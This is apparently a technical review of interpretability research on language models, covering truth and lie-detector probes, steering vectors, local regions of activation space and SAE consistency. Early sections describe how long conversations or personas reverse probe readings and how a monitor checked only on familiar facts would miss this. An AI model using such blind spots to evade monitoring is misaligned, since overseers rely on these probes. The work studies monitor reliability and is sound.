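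The effect was weaker in the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma and almost absent in the 4-billion version, although that may be because the smallest model handles long contexts poorly. Contrast-consistent search, a method that needs no labels, was less robust than the probe. After a long conversation, its directions often performed below chance even on generic questions. These results come from a small number of conversations, because each one needs its own set of questions.

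Lampinen and colleagues also tried steering with a different direction, fitted to activations just before the answer, where it predicted whether the right answer was "Yes". With no preceding text, adding this direction pushed Gemma towards answering "Yes" to the chakras questions. After the chakras conversation, adding it pushed Gemma towards "No". For the consciousness questions, the effect was similar before and after the conversation, so steering that works in one long conversation may not work in another. Because this direction comes from a different position in the text, the experiment does not show that the model uses the direction whose readings reversed.

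### Changed meaning or changed value?

A feature can give a different reading without changing its meaning. *Meandering on Manifolds*, a case study by the interpretability company Goodfire, describes how the activations of Llama 3.1 8B move along a curved surface of emotions as a story's mood changes. Each position on the surface represents the same emotion throughout. However, Goodfire assumed these meanings stay fixed by fitting a single surface to the activations, so the study does not show that they do.

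The reversal after the chakras conversation could mean two things. The direction may now represent something other than factuality, at least for answers about chakras. Or it may always have represented "true according to the current role", and the role has changed from a helpful assistant to a mystic. If so, the feature is stable and its label is wrong. In ordinary chats, what is true according to the assistant's role matches the facts so closely that a probe trained on those chats cannot separate the two.

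Lampinen and colleagues favour role-play as the explanation, and most of their results fit it. A mystic can believe in chakras and still accept that sound doesn't travel through a vacuum, which would explain why the readings for generic questions stay correct. The swings during the argument and the weak effect of stories also fit. But the results don't rule out that the direction changes meaning on one topic only, since correct readings for science questions don't show that the readings for questions about chakras are correct.

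Questions on which the candidate meanings disagree can help decide which one a direction has. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) gave three models, including Gemma 3 27B, personas whose beliefs contradict the facts, such as a flat-earther and a medieval physician. They defined truth by the model's "default belief", the answer it consistently gives as an ordinary assistant. In their most demanding test, they placed both the true answer and the persona's false answer after the same persona prompt. A probe should score the false answer higher if it tracks the persona's beliefs, and the true answer higher if it tracks default belief.

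Each score is the chance that a probe ranks a random true answer above a random false one, so 1 is perfect, 0.5 is random guessing and 0 is complete reversal. On Llama 3.3 70B, the probes from earlier work scored between 0.325 and 0.901. One of them, which reads the activations while the model answers the follow-up question "Did you lie?", scored 0.901 when true and false answers came with different prompts but 0.328 when they shared one. A new probe by von Klinski and colleagues scored 0.976 and never fell below 0.900 on any of the three models. Its training data included questions the model was told to answer wrongly, with labels based on the facts. So, at least within a single exchange, default belief can still be read from the activations even when the prompt pushes the model towards the opposite answer.

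The same study found a third candidate meaning, obedience to instructions. The researchers asked for a sum such as 7 + 6 with the answer in square brackets, and compared "(13)", which is correct but in the wrong brackets, with "[11]", which is wrong but follows the instruction. All but one of the earlier probes tended to score the wrong answer higher, and the exception gave reversed readings on several other tests. Probes named things like "truth" and "honesty" had partly been detecting obedience, and there are probably more such confusions. On Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe passed this test and two similar ones almost perfectly, but scored only 0.171 when true and false answers shared a persona prompt.

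Both this probe and the one that reversed after the chakras conversation were trained on questions with deliberately wrong answers, and both studies include Gemma 3 27B. The studies differ in context length, the topics of the training questions and the token at which they read the activation, so the reason for the different outcomes is unclear. Running the newer probe on the chakras conversation would help explain them. If it still ranked the facts higher, the activations would contain both assessments, and the older probe's direction would more plausibly represent the role's assessment. If it also reversed, researchers would need to train a probe on answers from within the conversation and check whether any direction there still separated true from false across many topics.

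Comparing the old and new directions would then show whether the encoding had moved. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) made this comparison for models before and after additional training in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* When they trained Llama 3.3 70B to speak as historical figures, the new truth direction stayed close to the old one, with a cosine of about 0.97 in one comparison and 0.82 in another. The cosine was about 0.58 when they studied emergent misalignment, in which training on narrow harmful data, such as bad medical advice, makes a model behave badly in general.

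The values also changed. On a scale where 0 is the average for false statements and 1 the average for true ones, training on historical figures raised the values of their era's false beliefs by only 0.05. Emergent misalignment raised the values of falsehoods such as denials of historical atrocities by 0.28. Sturgeon and colleagues trained a new probe for each retrained model so that a rotated direction wouldn't be mistaken for a changed value.

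Their findings about role-play count against "true according to the current role" as the general meaning of a truth direction. Prompting a model to play a historical figure changed its statements but had little effect on its truth readings. The direction separating falsehoods the figure would accept from those the figure would reject was almost perpendicular to the truth direction, with a cosine of −0.003. The main readings came from statements in the user's message, whereas Lampinen and colleagues read the model's own answers. Scoring the statements in the model's turn made no significant difference. A long conversation may still change the truth readings in ways that a persona prompt does not.

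Even a small change of prompt can change the fitted direction. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) found that truth probes trained on bare statements mostly had low cosine similarity to probes trained on prompts that ask whether the statement is correct, though probes trained under differently worded instructions had similar directions. The instruction also affected how well the probes generalised. There may be no single truth direction to preserve. *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026) cites a hypothesis that models represent truth with many directions, from general ones to ones that apply to a single domain.

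### Why steering fails on some inputs

Steering with a fixed vector assumes that the same shift works for every input. In the master's thesis *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Joschka Braun tested this assumption on Llama 2 7B Chat with 36 datasets, each about one behaviour or personality trait. For each of 250 prompts per dataset, Braun recorded the activation after an answer that showed the behaviour and after one that did not. The steering vector was the average difference between the two. Adding it made the behaviour more likely on average, but less likely for about a third of the test prompts. That share ranged from 3% to 50% across datasets.

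One of the two geometric measures that predicted which datasets would respond well to steering was directional agreement, the average cosine between the individual differences and the steering vector. A typical difference was about twice as long as the steering vector in the most steerable datasets, and more than four times as long in the least steerable ones. If all the differences in a dataset have the same length, this ratio is 1 divided by the average cosine, which would make the average cosines about 0.5 and less than 0.25. So the differences point in widely varying directions even where steering works well, and they mostly cancel out where it works badly.

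The other measure is how well the activations for the two sorts of answer separate along the steering vector:

d′ = |m₊ − m₋| / √((v₊ + v₋)/2)

Here m₊ and m₋ are the average positions of the two groups along the vector, and v₊ and v₋ are their variances. If the averages are 1 and −1, d′ is 4 when both standard deviations are 0.5, but 1 when both are 2. Datasets with a higher d′ had larger steering effects and fewer prompts that moved the wrong way. Braun concludes that a single shift is too simple for behaviours that the model doesn't encode linearly. That explanation is plausible, but the evidence is a correlation across datasets in one model.

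The test prompts came from the same datasets as the training prompts, so these failures occurred without any deliberate change of context. Changing the context can cause more failures. The thesis cites earlier work by Tan and colleagues, who found that steering vectors often generalise poorly when the prompts change.

Braun also built vectors from seven types of training prompt, for example with or without instructions and worked examples. Vectors for the same behaviour had cosine similarities between 0.07 and 0.86, yet they were about equally effective on average. Part of the difference in direction is expected, because the activation is recorded before the answer for some prompt types and after it for others, when the model has a different next word to compute. The vectors tended to succeed on the same datasets, but their success on individual prompts was much less closely related and sometimes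 negatively correlated. Two vectors with similar average effects may therefore not represent the same feature.

### Stability in relations

*Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (Hu, Niu and Varma, 2026) proposes that concepts are stable, even if context changes their vectors, because the relations among their context-dependent representations are consistent. The study covered 23 models with up to 32 billion parameters, none of them trained as a chat assistant. It uses "concept" to mean what a word stands for, such as a lemon, rather than a property of a whole statement, such as "factual".

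They placed about 1,000 words in a neutral sentence ("Thinking of the following concept: lemon.") and in five other sentences that draw attention to, for example, the concept's sensory properties or a typical situation. A word's displacement is its activation in one of the five sentences minus its activation in the neutral one. If a context displaced every word in the same way, one steering vector could reproduce that context's effect.

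The displacements varied too much for one vector to capture a context's full effect. The direction with the most variation accounted for only 7% to 15% of the total. The words did share part of their movement, since the reported spread corresponds to a typical angle of about 38 to 50 degrees from the average direction, compared with 90 degrees for random directions. One vector therefore captures part of what a context does. The rest is not just noise, because concrete words varied less in direction than abstract ones, and words with many close neighbours in meaning moved less far, although these correlations were modest (between −0.21 and −0.41).

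To test whether models share this pattern, Hu and colleagues used similarities in one model to predict displacements in another. Suppose that in Qwen the displacement of "lemon" has a cosine of 0.9 with that of "lime" and 0.1 with that of "justice". The prediction for "lemon" in Llama is then 0.9 times Llama's displacement of "lime" plus 0.1 times its displacement of "justice", divided by the total weight of 1. Hu and colleagues used 80% of the words to predict the other 20%. Predictions from Qwen2.5-7B to three other models were clearly better than predictions with shuffled weights, which were close to useless.

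This is good evidence for a form of cross-model stability. It is weaker evidence that relations survive a change of context within one model, because two models could agree with each other in every context even if each context completely rearranged their concepts. The chakras conversation did change a relation. Before it, factual answers about chakras scored above non-factual ones, as they did for physics. Afterwards, the order reversed for chakras but not for physics. Checking a monitor against familiar facts during the conversation would not have revealed the reversal.

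### Consistent dimensions and influential ones

Paraphrasing is a smaller change of context, since it changes the wording but keeps the meaning. Grant and Wang used paraphrases to split the activations of GPT-2, Mistral-7B, Llama-3-8B and two sizes of Llama-2 into dimensions that depend on phrasing and dimensions that do not.

1. Run 200 pairs of paraphrased sentences through the model and average each sentence's activations at a layer about two-thirds of the way through.
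2. Compress each average to 128 numbers.
3. Subtract one sentence's numbers from its paraphrase's to get a difference Δ for each pair.
4. Average the matrices ΔΔᵀ over all the pairs and compute the eigenvectors of the result. These are directions, and the eigenvalue of each is the mean squared difference between paraphrases along it.
5. Label the 20 directions with the largest eigenvalues phrasing-dependent and the 20 with the smallest phrasing-invariant.

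For two sentence-paraphrase pairs with differences of (2, 0.1) and (2, −0.1), the mean squared difference is 4 along the first dimension and 0.01 along the second, so the first dimension depends on phrasing and the second hardly does. The method comes from the theory of gluing, but it cannot detect an inconsistent loop because it compares each sentence only with its own paraphrase.

Grant and Wang then removed the phrasing-dependent dimensions and measured how much the model's next-token probabilities changed. They compared this with removing random sets of dimensions matched in number and total variance. Removing the phrasing-dependent dimensions changed the probabilities 3.45 times as much in Mistral-7B and 26.5 times as much in the larger Llama-2, with the other models in between.

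The experiment does not isolate the reason, but it may be that influence is measured by the effect on the next word, which depends on phrasing as well as meaning. "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris" and "Paris is home to the Eiffel Tower" express the same fact, yet the word after "The Eiffel Tower is in" is "Paris", and the word after "Paris is home to" is "the". A model that doesn't represent the phrasing can't predict either word. Whether the ratio is above or below 1 matters more than its exact size, which depends heavily on the layer. In GPT-2 the ratio was 18.2 at the layer used for the main result, 2.96 at the next layer and 87.3 at the last.

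These ratios compare phrasing-dependent dimensions with random ones, not with the invariant ones. When Mistral-7B generated text, removing the phrasing-dependent dimensions raised the share of repetitive text from 0.18 to 0.90, while removing the invariant dimensions raised it only to 0.21. But the invariant dimensions may vary little from one sentence to another, in which case removing them changes the activations less.

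Invariance also doesn't guarantee that a dimension carries much meaning. Using only the 20 invariant dimensions, Grant and Wang could pick the right fact out of 200 in 60% to 68% of cases, far above the 0.5% expected by chance. But random sets of 20 dimensions also did well, and in Mistral-7B they did slightly better than the invariant ones (69.8% against 68.0%). In GPT-2, the invariant dimensions did much better than the random sets (60.0% against 33.8%).

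A dimension can therefore be consistent without being causally important, or important without being consistent, so a researcher has to measure the two separately. In Mistral-7B, removing the dimensions that agreed most between paraphrases barely changed how repetitive the model's text was, while removing those that agreed least made it keep repeating itself.

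## Does activation space have regions with their own features?

The experiments on conversations, personas and paraphrases used contexts that researchers had chosen. A test of local consistency could instead define regions by grouping activations that the network processes similarly or that lie close together. The result would then depend on how the researcher defines the regions, including how small they are.

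Suppose the readings of a feature follow the curve x² as x goes from 0 to 1, so the slope at x is 2x. If a researcher divides this range into regions 0.1 wide and fits a straight line in each, the slopes of neighbouring regions differ by 0.2. If the regions are 0.01 wide, the slopes differ by only 0.02, although the feature is the same. Any smooth function looks linear in a small enough region, so close agreement between neighbours means little unless the researcher has a reason for choosing that region size.

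Researchers have tried four kinds of region.

| Kind of region | Two activations belong together if | The boundaries depend on |
|---|---|---|
| Polytope | they switch on the same neurons in later layers | the network's weights |
| Stable region | moving from one to the other barely changes the output | the weights and the measure of output |
| Statistical cluster | they lie near the same centre | the sampled text and the number of clusters |
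| Curved surface | they lie on the same fitted surface | the sampled text and the type of surface |

### Linear pieces of a network

Many networks use neurons that output max(0, s), where s is a weighted sum of the neuron's inputs plus a constant. A neuron like this is on when s is positive and off otherwise. In a network made only of these neurons, the output changes linearly with the input until a neuron switches on or off. The activations that share one pattern of on and off neurons form a polytope, a shape with flat sides.

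Adding the same steering vector can have different effects in different polytopes. For example, suppose a network turns an activation (x, y) into max(0, x) + max(0, y), and the steering vector is (1, 1). Adding it raises the output from 2 to 4 if the activation starts at (1, 1), and from 1 to 2 if it starts at (1, −3). If the activation starts at (−3, −3), the output stays at 0.

The polytope lens, proposed in 2022, describes networks in terms of these pieces. It argues that a direction may have different meanings in different polytopes. But adjacent polytopes differ in the state of only one neuron and usually compute similar functions, so the proposal suggests that a feature might be a group of nearby polytopes.

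Their experiments gave the idea mixed support. Most clusters of GPT-2 activations had one recognisable meaning, such as DNA strings or a particular emotion. In an image classifier, boundaries were slightly denser between images of different classes than between images of the same class. The lens predicted that the classifier's answer would change where enlarging an activation moved it across many boundaries, but many changes occurred where there were few boundaries. The directions that a standard factorisation method found in GPT-2 mostly kept one meaning across polytopes, as one would expect if features were global.

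Polytopes are also awkward to use. Their number grows exponentially with the number of neurons, and most current language models have smooth neurons, so there are no sharp boundaries between polytopes. Transformers, the kind of network behind these models, also rescale each activation before a layer reads it. If an activation's meaning depended on its polytope, rescaling could change that meaning by moving the activation into a different polytope. Storing meaning in directions would avoid this problem, because rescaling doesn't change an activation's direction. The two views are compatible if every boundary passes through the origin, because rescaling then never moves an activation across a boundary.

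### Regions where the output barely changes

Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, looked for larger regions by measuring outputs. They took the activations A and B of two prompts at the last token, just after the first layer. They then ran the first prompt again with its activation replaced by

A + α(B − A)

for 50 values of α between 0 and 1. For each value they measured how far the activation after the last layer had moved from its original position, as a share of the distance at α = 1.

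In a linear network, this share would equal α. For "The house at the end of the street was very" and the same sentence ending in "in" instead of "very", the share stayed nearly flat, jumped, and then flattened again. Janiak and colleagues interpret the flat parts as two stable regions and the jump as the boundary between them. For sentences ending in "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", the share rose almost in a straight line. They take this as a sign that both activations lie in one region.

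The straight line is weaker evidence than the jump. Untrained networks, which have no stable regions, also produced nearly straight lines. And because every curve is scaled to end at 1, its shape doesn't show whether the total change was small.

The jumps were not limited to a few sentences. Across 1,000 pairs of unrelated prompts from English books, the typical curve was steeper in larger models, from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, and became steeper during training. Janiak and colleagues saw similar results in several other model families, but not in Gemma.

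The regions seemed much larger than polytopes because the path between two quite different prompts had only one jump, even though many neurons probably switched along it. Janiak and colleagues did not count the switches, and they call their evidence on size indirect.

Local features are hard to fit by their effects inside a stable region. A small step in any direction barely changes the output, so comparing outputs does not reveal which direction the model uses. The distance to the region's edge is more informative, because it may be shorter in some directions than in others.

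### Directions to which a model is most sensitive

Superposition gives a reason to expect such differences. A network that computes with many overlapping features has to suppress false readings, like the English recipe's reading for "in French", and preserve true ones. *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, 2026) tested whether a model responds more readily to a push along one feature's direction than along a mixture of two, as this idea implies.

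1. Take the last-token activation of a five-token text at layer 2.
2. Rotate it towards a chosen direction by a growing angle, keeping its length fixed.
3. Run the remaining layers and measure how far the activation at the second-to-last layer moves. Use the median over 30 texts.
4. Record the angle at which this movement passes a threshold, set at half the smaller of the two maximum movements that the pair of directions produces separately.
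5. Repeat with mixtures of the two directions in different proportions.

They then fitted an exponent p to the results for each pair:

aᵖ + bᵖ = 1

Here a is the push along the first direction when the mixture reaches the threshold, divided by the push that direction needs alone, and b is the same ratio for the second direction. With p = 2, an equal mixture reaches the threshold when a and b are both 0.71. If the two directions are equally sensitive, the mixture needs the same total push as either direction alone. With p = 2.4, a and b must both reach 0.75, so the total push must be about 6% larger. If p were infinite, it would have to be 41% larger.

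Each concept direction came from at least 30 matched pairs of prompts, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home". The concepts covered 10 natural languages, 9 programming languages and 14 properties such as gender and wealth. Another group of directions came from MELBO, a method that searches for directions with large effects on later layers. The strictest control used the same averaging as the concept directions but paired the texts at random, so the pairs had no concept in common.

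| Directions in Gemma-2-9B | Mean p | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Concepts from matched prompts | 2.42 | 2.29–2.62 |
| Most active SAE entries | 2.28 | 2.14–2.47 |
| MELBO | 2.21 | 2.01–2.42 |
| Differences between random texts | 2.05 | 2.00–2.10 |
| Principal components | 2.03 | 1.94–2.12 |
| Random | 2.03 | 2.00–2.07 |

The difference between concepts and controls is clear but small. The median exponent for concept pairs was 2.30, so an equal mixture needs a push only about 5% larger. The exponent also fell steadily from about 2.4 to 2.0 as Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim rotated the concept directions towards random ones. Concept directions had exponents above 2 in five other models.

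The true exponent p may be higher than the measured one if the concept directions are only approximately right. In a small artificial network whose features were known exactly, p was 3 to 3.4 for the true directions. It fell to 2.3 to 2.6 when the test directions had a cosine of about 0.8 with the true ones. That network has only two layers and an unusual type of neuron, so the result is better evidence for the method than for any estimate of p in language models.

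This is evidence that some directions matter to the model's computation, and it favours the view that these directions hold across regions. The result for concepts also held when the starting activations came from English Wikipedia, Chinese Wikipedia or computer code. But a median over 30 texts can hide cases where a direction has no special status near some of the texts. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim also note that the model could produce the flat response by pushing activations back towards a curved surface, without having features that keep the same direction everywhere.

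In preliminary attempts to find features by searching for high values of the exponent p, the two researchers found directions that did not otherwise behave like features. They concluded that p above 2 is probably necessary for a direction to be a feature, but not sufficient.

### Clusters with local directions

A cluster can have its own set of directions. Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, divided activation space in this way with a Mixture of Factor Analyzers (MFA), a statistical method from 1996. If an activation x belongs to region k, the method describes it as

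x = μₖ + Wₖzₖ + ε

μₖ is the centre of the region, called its centroid. The columns of Wₖ are the region's local directions, the numbers in zₖ are the distances along them, and ε is noise. Suppose a region has the centroid (4, 1) and a single local direction, (0, 1). The activation (4, 3) is then the centroid plus 2 times the local direction. Another region can have a different direction, or the same direction with a different meaning.

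The procedure has five steps.

1. Collect 100 million activations from one layer while the model reads general text.
2. Choose the number of regions (1,000, 8,000 or 32,000) and place their centroids with a standard clustering algorithm.
3. Give each region ten local directions, and adjust all the centroids, directions and region frequencies until the observed activations are as probable as possible.
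4. For a new activation, calculate the probability that it belongs to each region.
5. Describe the activation by its probable regions and its position within them.

The probability in the fourth step is

Rₖ(x) = πₖpₖ(x) / (π₁p₁(x) + π₂p₂(x) + …)

where πₖ is the frequency of region k and pₖ(x) is the probability density that the region assigns to x. If two regions are equally frequent and assign densities of 0.08 and 0.02, the probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2.

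Shafran and colleagues applied the method to two layers each of Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B. One region in Llama contained activations for the word "National". Moving an activation towards the region's centroid made words such as "Association" and "Museum" more likely to come next. One local direction promoted "League" and "Football", and another promoted "Commission" and "Congress".

However, a single local direction is not a well-defined feature. Rotating a region's ten directions within the subspace they span leaves the fit unchanged, so the data determine the subspace but not the individual directions. A region also doesn't always correspond to a concept. For example, separate regions for happiness and surprise belonged to a larger neighbourhood for emotions. A language model judged that 61% of 670 regions shared a theme with at least one of their three nearest neighbours, and 20% shared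 it with all three. The fit doesn't show whether such regions combine into one concept.

The size of the regions also depends partly on how many the researcher chooses to use. Adding regions made most of them narrow in Gemma, each covering a specific word or pattern, but most regions in Llama stayed broad even with 32,000 of them.

Shafran and colleagues compared how much of each description people could interpret. They took 50 activations per method and weighted each part of a description by its vector length. On average, 96% of an MFA description was interpretable, against 29% for SAEs. But the two methods had to meet different standards. An SAE entry passed if its existing label fitted the text, while a local MFA term passed if the activation's nearest neighbours shared a concept that distant members of the region lacked. An MFA description also has only two main parts, so a long, interpretable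 centroid is enough for a high score.

Tests of causal influence are more informative. One benchmark tests whether changing selected parts of an activation changes the model's answer about an entity's continent, language or country. Another tests this for the position of the right answer in a multiple-choice question. Shafran and colleagues found the regions without labels, then used labelled examples to select the relevant parts, as the benchmark does for SAEs. Desiderata-based masking (DBM) and distributed alignment search (DAS), two other methods in the comparison, use labels throughout. DBM learns which coordinates to select, and DAS learns a subspace.

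| Model and task | Principal components | SAE | MFA | DBM | DAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, continent | 70.0 | 71.7 | 85.7 | 69.7 | 84.2 |
| Gemma, language | 56.0 | 58.9 | 64.0 | 58.0 | 69.7 |
| Gemma, country | 53.0 | 56.1 | 60.0 | 65.0 | 67.7 |
| Gemma, multiple choice | 77.9 | 64.9 | 80.2 | 82.1 | 92.0 |
| Llama, continent | 74.0 | 70.6 | 81.6 | 78.1 | 81.1 |
| Llama, language | 57.0 | 56.8 | 67.3 | 63.1 | 69.1 |
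| Llama, country | 54.0 | 57.6 | 62.8 | 60.4 | 64.1 |
| Llama, multiple choice | 74.3 | 65.6 | 70.5 | 75.0 | 91.7 |

MFA was more accurate than the SAEs on all eight tasks and more accurate than DBM on five. It narrowly beat DAS on both continent tasks but was more than 10 points behind it on multiple choice. Part of the advantage over SAEs may come from the training data, since Shafran and colleagues fitted new, smaller MFAs to the benchmark's training examples for this test.

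For steering, they moved an activation part of the way to a centroid:

new activation = (1 − α)x + αμ

Setting α = 0.5 moves an activation of (3, 1) halfway to a centroid of (1, 5), giving (2, 3). In a test on Gemma, adding the centroid as an ordinary steering vector scored only 0.12 on average, compared with 0.24 for this method, so a centroid is better understood as a point in activation space than as a direction.

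A language model rated the steered text for fluency and for how well it expressed the intended concept. The median combined score was about twice that of SAE features in Gemma and about a third higher in Llama, except at Llama's earlier layer. The gain came from stronger expression of the concept, since fluency was slightly lower on average. Each method steered towards its own list of concepts, so some of the difference may come from easier targets.

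### A circle as one feature

Some local directions change from place to place because they belong to a single curved feature. The circle of weekdays is the best-known candidate. We can place Monday at (1, 0) on a circle of radius 1, and each later day another seventh of a turn (about 51.4 degrees) round. The tangent at each day is the initial direction of movement along the circle towards the next day.

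| Day | Position | Tangent | Cosine with Monday's tangent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | (1.00, 0.00) | (0.00, 1.00) | 1.00 |
| Tuesday | (0.62, 0.78) | (−0.78, 0.62) | 0.62 |
| Wednesday | (−0.22, 0.97) | (−0.97, −0.22) | −0.22 |
| Thursday | (−0.90, 0.43) | (−0.43, −0.90) | −0.90 |

A researcher who compared local directions for "later in the week" would find that Monday's and Thursday's are almost opposite, and might conclude that the concept had reversed. Yet one rule moves every day to the next:

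(x, y) → (0.62x − 0.78y, 0.78x + 0.62y)

The rule is a rotation by 51.4 degrees everywhere on the circle. No steering vector can replace it, because the steps from each day to the next form a closed loop and average to exactly zero over the week. The tangent returns to its starting direction after a full turn, so this loop has no sign conflict like the one between the four axes in the earlier invented example.

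*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024), where Joshua Engels and colleagues reported the circle, tested models on calendar arithmetic, such as finding the day two days after Monday. It presents the results as evidence that models use such circles as units of computation. But GPT-2 has a circle and still gets only trivial accuracy, so a circle alone is not enough for the task. Such shapes may also be uncommon. A co-author later said that, among about 2,000 clusters of SAE entries in Mistral 7B, only those for weekdays and months looked clearly interesting, though the search method may have missed others.

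Seven points can form a ring even if the space between them has no meaning. *Spokes, not a Ring* (2026) disputes that the points form a ring and examines the space between them using sentences about uncertain schedules, such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves." One experiment used 6,720 of these sentences as prompts, ranging in five steps from certainty about one day to certainty about the other, and recorded Llama-3.1-8B's activations at the final full stop.

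Pairs of distant days are especially useful for this question. If uncertainty moved an activation along a ring of radius 1, an even mixture of two days would stay at distance 1 from the centre. If the model averaged two separate directions, the mixture would lie halfway along the straight line between them. That point is 0.90 from the centre for neighbouring days, which is hard to distinguish from 1, but only 0.22 for days three apart.

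Steering experiments suggest that the path taken between two points in activation space can affect a model's predictions. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) studied a model predicting numbers that follow a bell curve, and steered its activations from those for a mean of 300 towards those for a mean of 700. Steering along a straight line made the predictions much too spread out by the time their mean reached 500, while steering along a curve fitted to the activations kept the spread roughly right.

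A curved surface can also have more than one stable coordinate. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026), a model read random walks on a graph whose points were named with arbitrary words. The researchers fitted a two-dimensional surface to the activations. Steering along either coordinate changed one aspect of the position with little effect on the other.

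### The case for global directions

A curved feature can still have a fairly simple global description. The weekday circle lies in a single plane, and dividing the space into regions would only add seven local approximations of the circle.

Some of the evidence from Shafran and colleagues also favours global methods. Their single factor analysis, which uses one set of directions for the whole space, matched MFA on the questions about continents, languages and countries. On multiple choice it scored only 35.0% in Gemma and 34.8% in Llama, less than half of MFA's scores. They take this as evidence that harder tasks need regions.

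However, that comparison changed both the number of regions and the total number of directions. The single analysis had as many directions as one region of the mixture, at most 50, while the mixture had at least 100 regions. Principal component analysis is also global, but it scored 77.9% in Gemma, close to MFA's 80.2%, and beat MFA in Llama. So the single analysis may have failed because it had too few directions. A global method with as many directions as the whole mixture would be a fairer test.

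ReFT-r1 steered better than any other method that acted on activations, including MFA. It learns one direction per concept from labelled examples and adds that direction regardless of region. Asking for the concept in the prompt also outperformed MFA. Global directions can therefore work better than regions when a researcher already knows the concept and has labels. Regions are more useful for finding concepts without labels, where MFA usually did better than SAEs.

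Local descriptions don't use fewer vectors, either. An MFA with 8,000 regions contains 8,000 centroids and 80,000 local directions, about as many vectors as the 65,000-entry SAE that Shafran and colleagues used for Gemma. Reconstruction error isn't a clear reason to choose either method, because the largest MFA had a lower error than the SAE at two of the four layers (4.48 against 4.60 in Gemma and 0.004 against 0.023 in Llama) and a higher error at the other two. The paper's text, however, describes the SAE errors as lower throughout.

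The main practical risk of a local description is choosing the wrong region. MFA assigns every activation to some region, even if the activation is unlike anything in the training text and no region fits it well. A monitor using only the local directions would then apply them where they may not be valid, so it would also need to check how well the region fits. A global probe avoids the choice of region, but it too gives a reading for activations unlike its training examples.

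## Do repeated searches find the same features?

Shafran and colleagues compared their clusters with a 65,000-entry SAE from a single training run. If training with another seed, which sets the random starting numbers, produces a different dictionary of features, a feature from the first run may be an accident of that run. Asking whether it keeps its meaning from one region to the next would then have little point. Tests of search stability therefore compare dictionaries trained with different seeds.

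### How to compare two dictionaries

The order of the entries in a dictionary is arbitrary, so entry 12 from one run may correspond to entry 9,041 from another. Researchers therefore pair the entries one to one to maximize the sum of their cosine similarities. For thousands of entries, they use the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the best pairing without trying every possible one.

Suppose the best pairing of two three-entry dictionaries has cosines of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.25. A researcher can report the average, 0.70, or the fraction of pairs that count as shared because they reach a threshold such as 0.7, which is two thirds. Neither number determines the other. Cosines of 0.69, 0.69 and 0.72 also average 0.70, but only a third of those pairs count as shared.

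The result also depends on which vectors the researcher compares. Each SAE entry has a decoder vector, which it adds to the reconstruction, and an encoder vector, which determines when it is active. Two entries with identical decoder vectors can be active on different texts. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) therefore reports three scores: the average best cosine, the share of entries whose best cosine is above 0.7, and the share whose encoder and decoder pairings agree, with both cosines above 0.7.

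The method of pairing seems to matter less. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) paired entries in a vision model by how strongly they responded to 50,000 images instead of by direction, and the ranking of methods by consistency stayed the same. Some researchers skip one-to-one pairing and compare each entry with its nearest neighbour in the other dictionary, so two entries can share a partner. This has changed the results very little in language models.

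Every score needs a null baseline, because even matched sets of random directions score above zero. If we ignore signs, two sets of 16 random directions in eight dimensions have an average matched cosine of roughly 0.6. The baseline is much lower in a space with hundreds of dimensions.

### Why one study reports 30% and another 0.80

Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found that two SAEs trained on Llama 3 8B shared only 30% of their features. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders*, reported an average cosine of about 0.80 and concluded that high consistency is attainable. The studies differ in several ways, including the measure of consistency they report.

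| | Paulo and Belrose | Song and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Result | 30% of features shared | Average cosine of 0.80 |
| Language model | Llama 3 8B | Pythia-160M |
| Dictionary size | About 131,000 | 16,384 |
| Vectors compared | Encoder and decoder, both with a cosine of at least 0.7 | Decoder only, ignoring sign |
| Choice of settings | Not selected for consistency | The most consistent of those tried |

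Both results are for TopK SAEs, so architecture does not explain the gap. TopK SAEs keep the k strongest entries for each activation and set the rest to zero, rather than using a sparsity penalty.

The choice of metric explains part of the difference. Paulo and Belrose also trained SAEs on Pythia-160M and counted 42% of features as shared. The average similarity was 0.72 for features whose encoder and decoder pairings agreed and 0.33 for the others, so the overall average must lie between about 0.5 and 0.72. The SAEs look more consistent by average similarity than by the percentage of shared features, but their average is still below 0.80.

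Some of the remaining gap probably comes from the choice of settings. Song and colleagues tried several settings for each type of SAE and kept the one with the highest consistency, so 0.80 is closer to their best possible result than to a typical one. Dictionary size may also contribute. The Llama dictionary was eight times as large, and in Paulo and Belrose's experiments on Pythia-160M, the shared fraction fell as the dictionary grew and when more entries could be active at once.

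The effect of training is harder to judge. Agreement rose with longer training in both studies. On Pythia-160M, Paulo and Belrose trained their SAEs on 16 times as much text as Song and colleagues did, but in larger batches, so their SAEs received only about half as many updates.

Features also varied widely around the average of 0.80. Song and colleagues grouped the matched pairs from two runs by how often they were active. The average cosine was 0.51 for the rarest group and 0.96 for the most frequent. A language model also rated the similarity of the paired features' automatically generated explanations on a scale from 1 to 10. The ratings averaged 8.3 for pairs with cosines above 0.58 and 1.7 for those with the lowest cosines. Song and colleagues warn that features for infrequent behaviours or languages with little training text may be inconsistent. Researchers may have few other examples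 to check in these cases.

New features keep appearing even after several searches. When Paulo and Belrose compared nine SAEs, about 35% of the entries in a typical one had no partner in any of the other eight. Some of these were easy to interpret. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and a language model given that explanation could predict its activity with 86.5% accuracy. Its closest counterpart in another run had a cosine similarity of only 0.10. So if one SAE has no entry for a concept, the model may still represent it.

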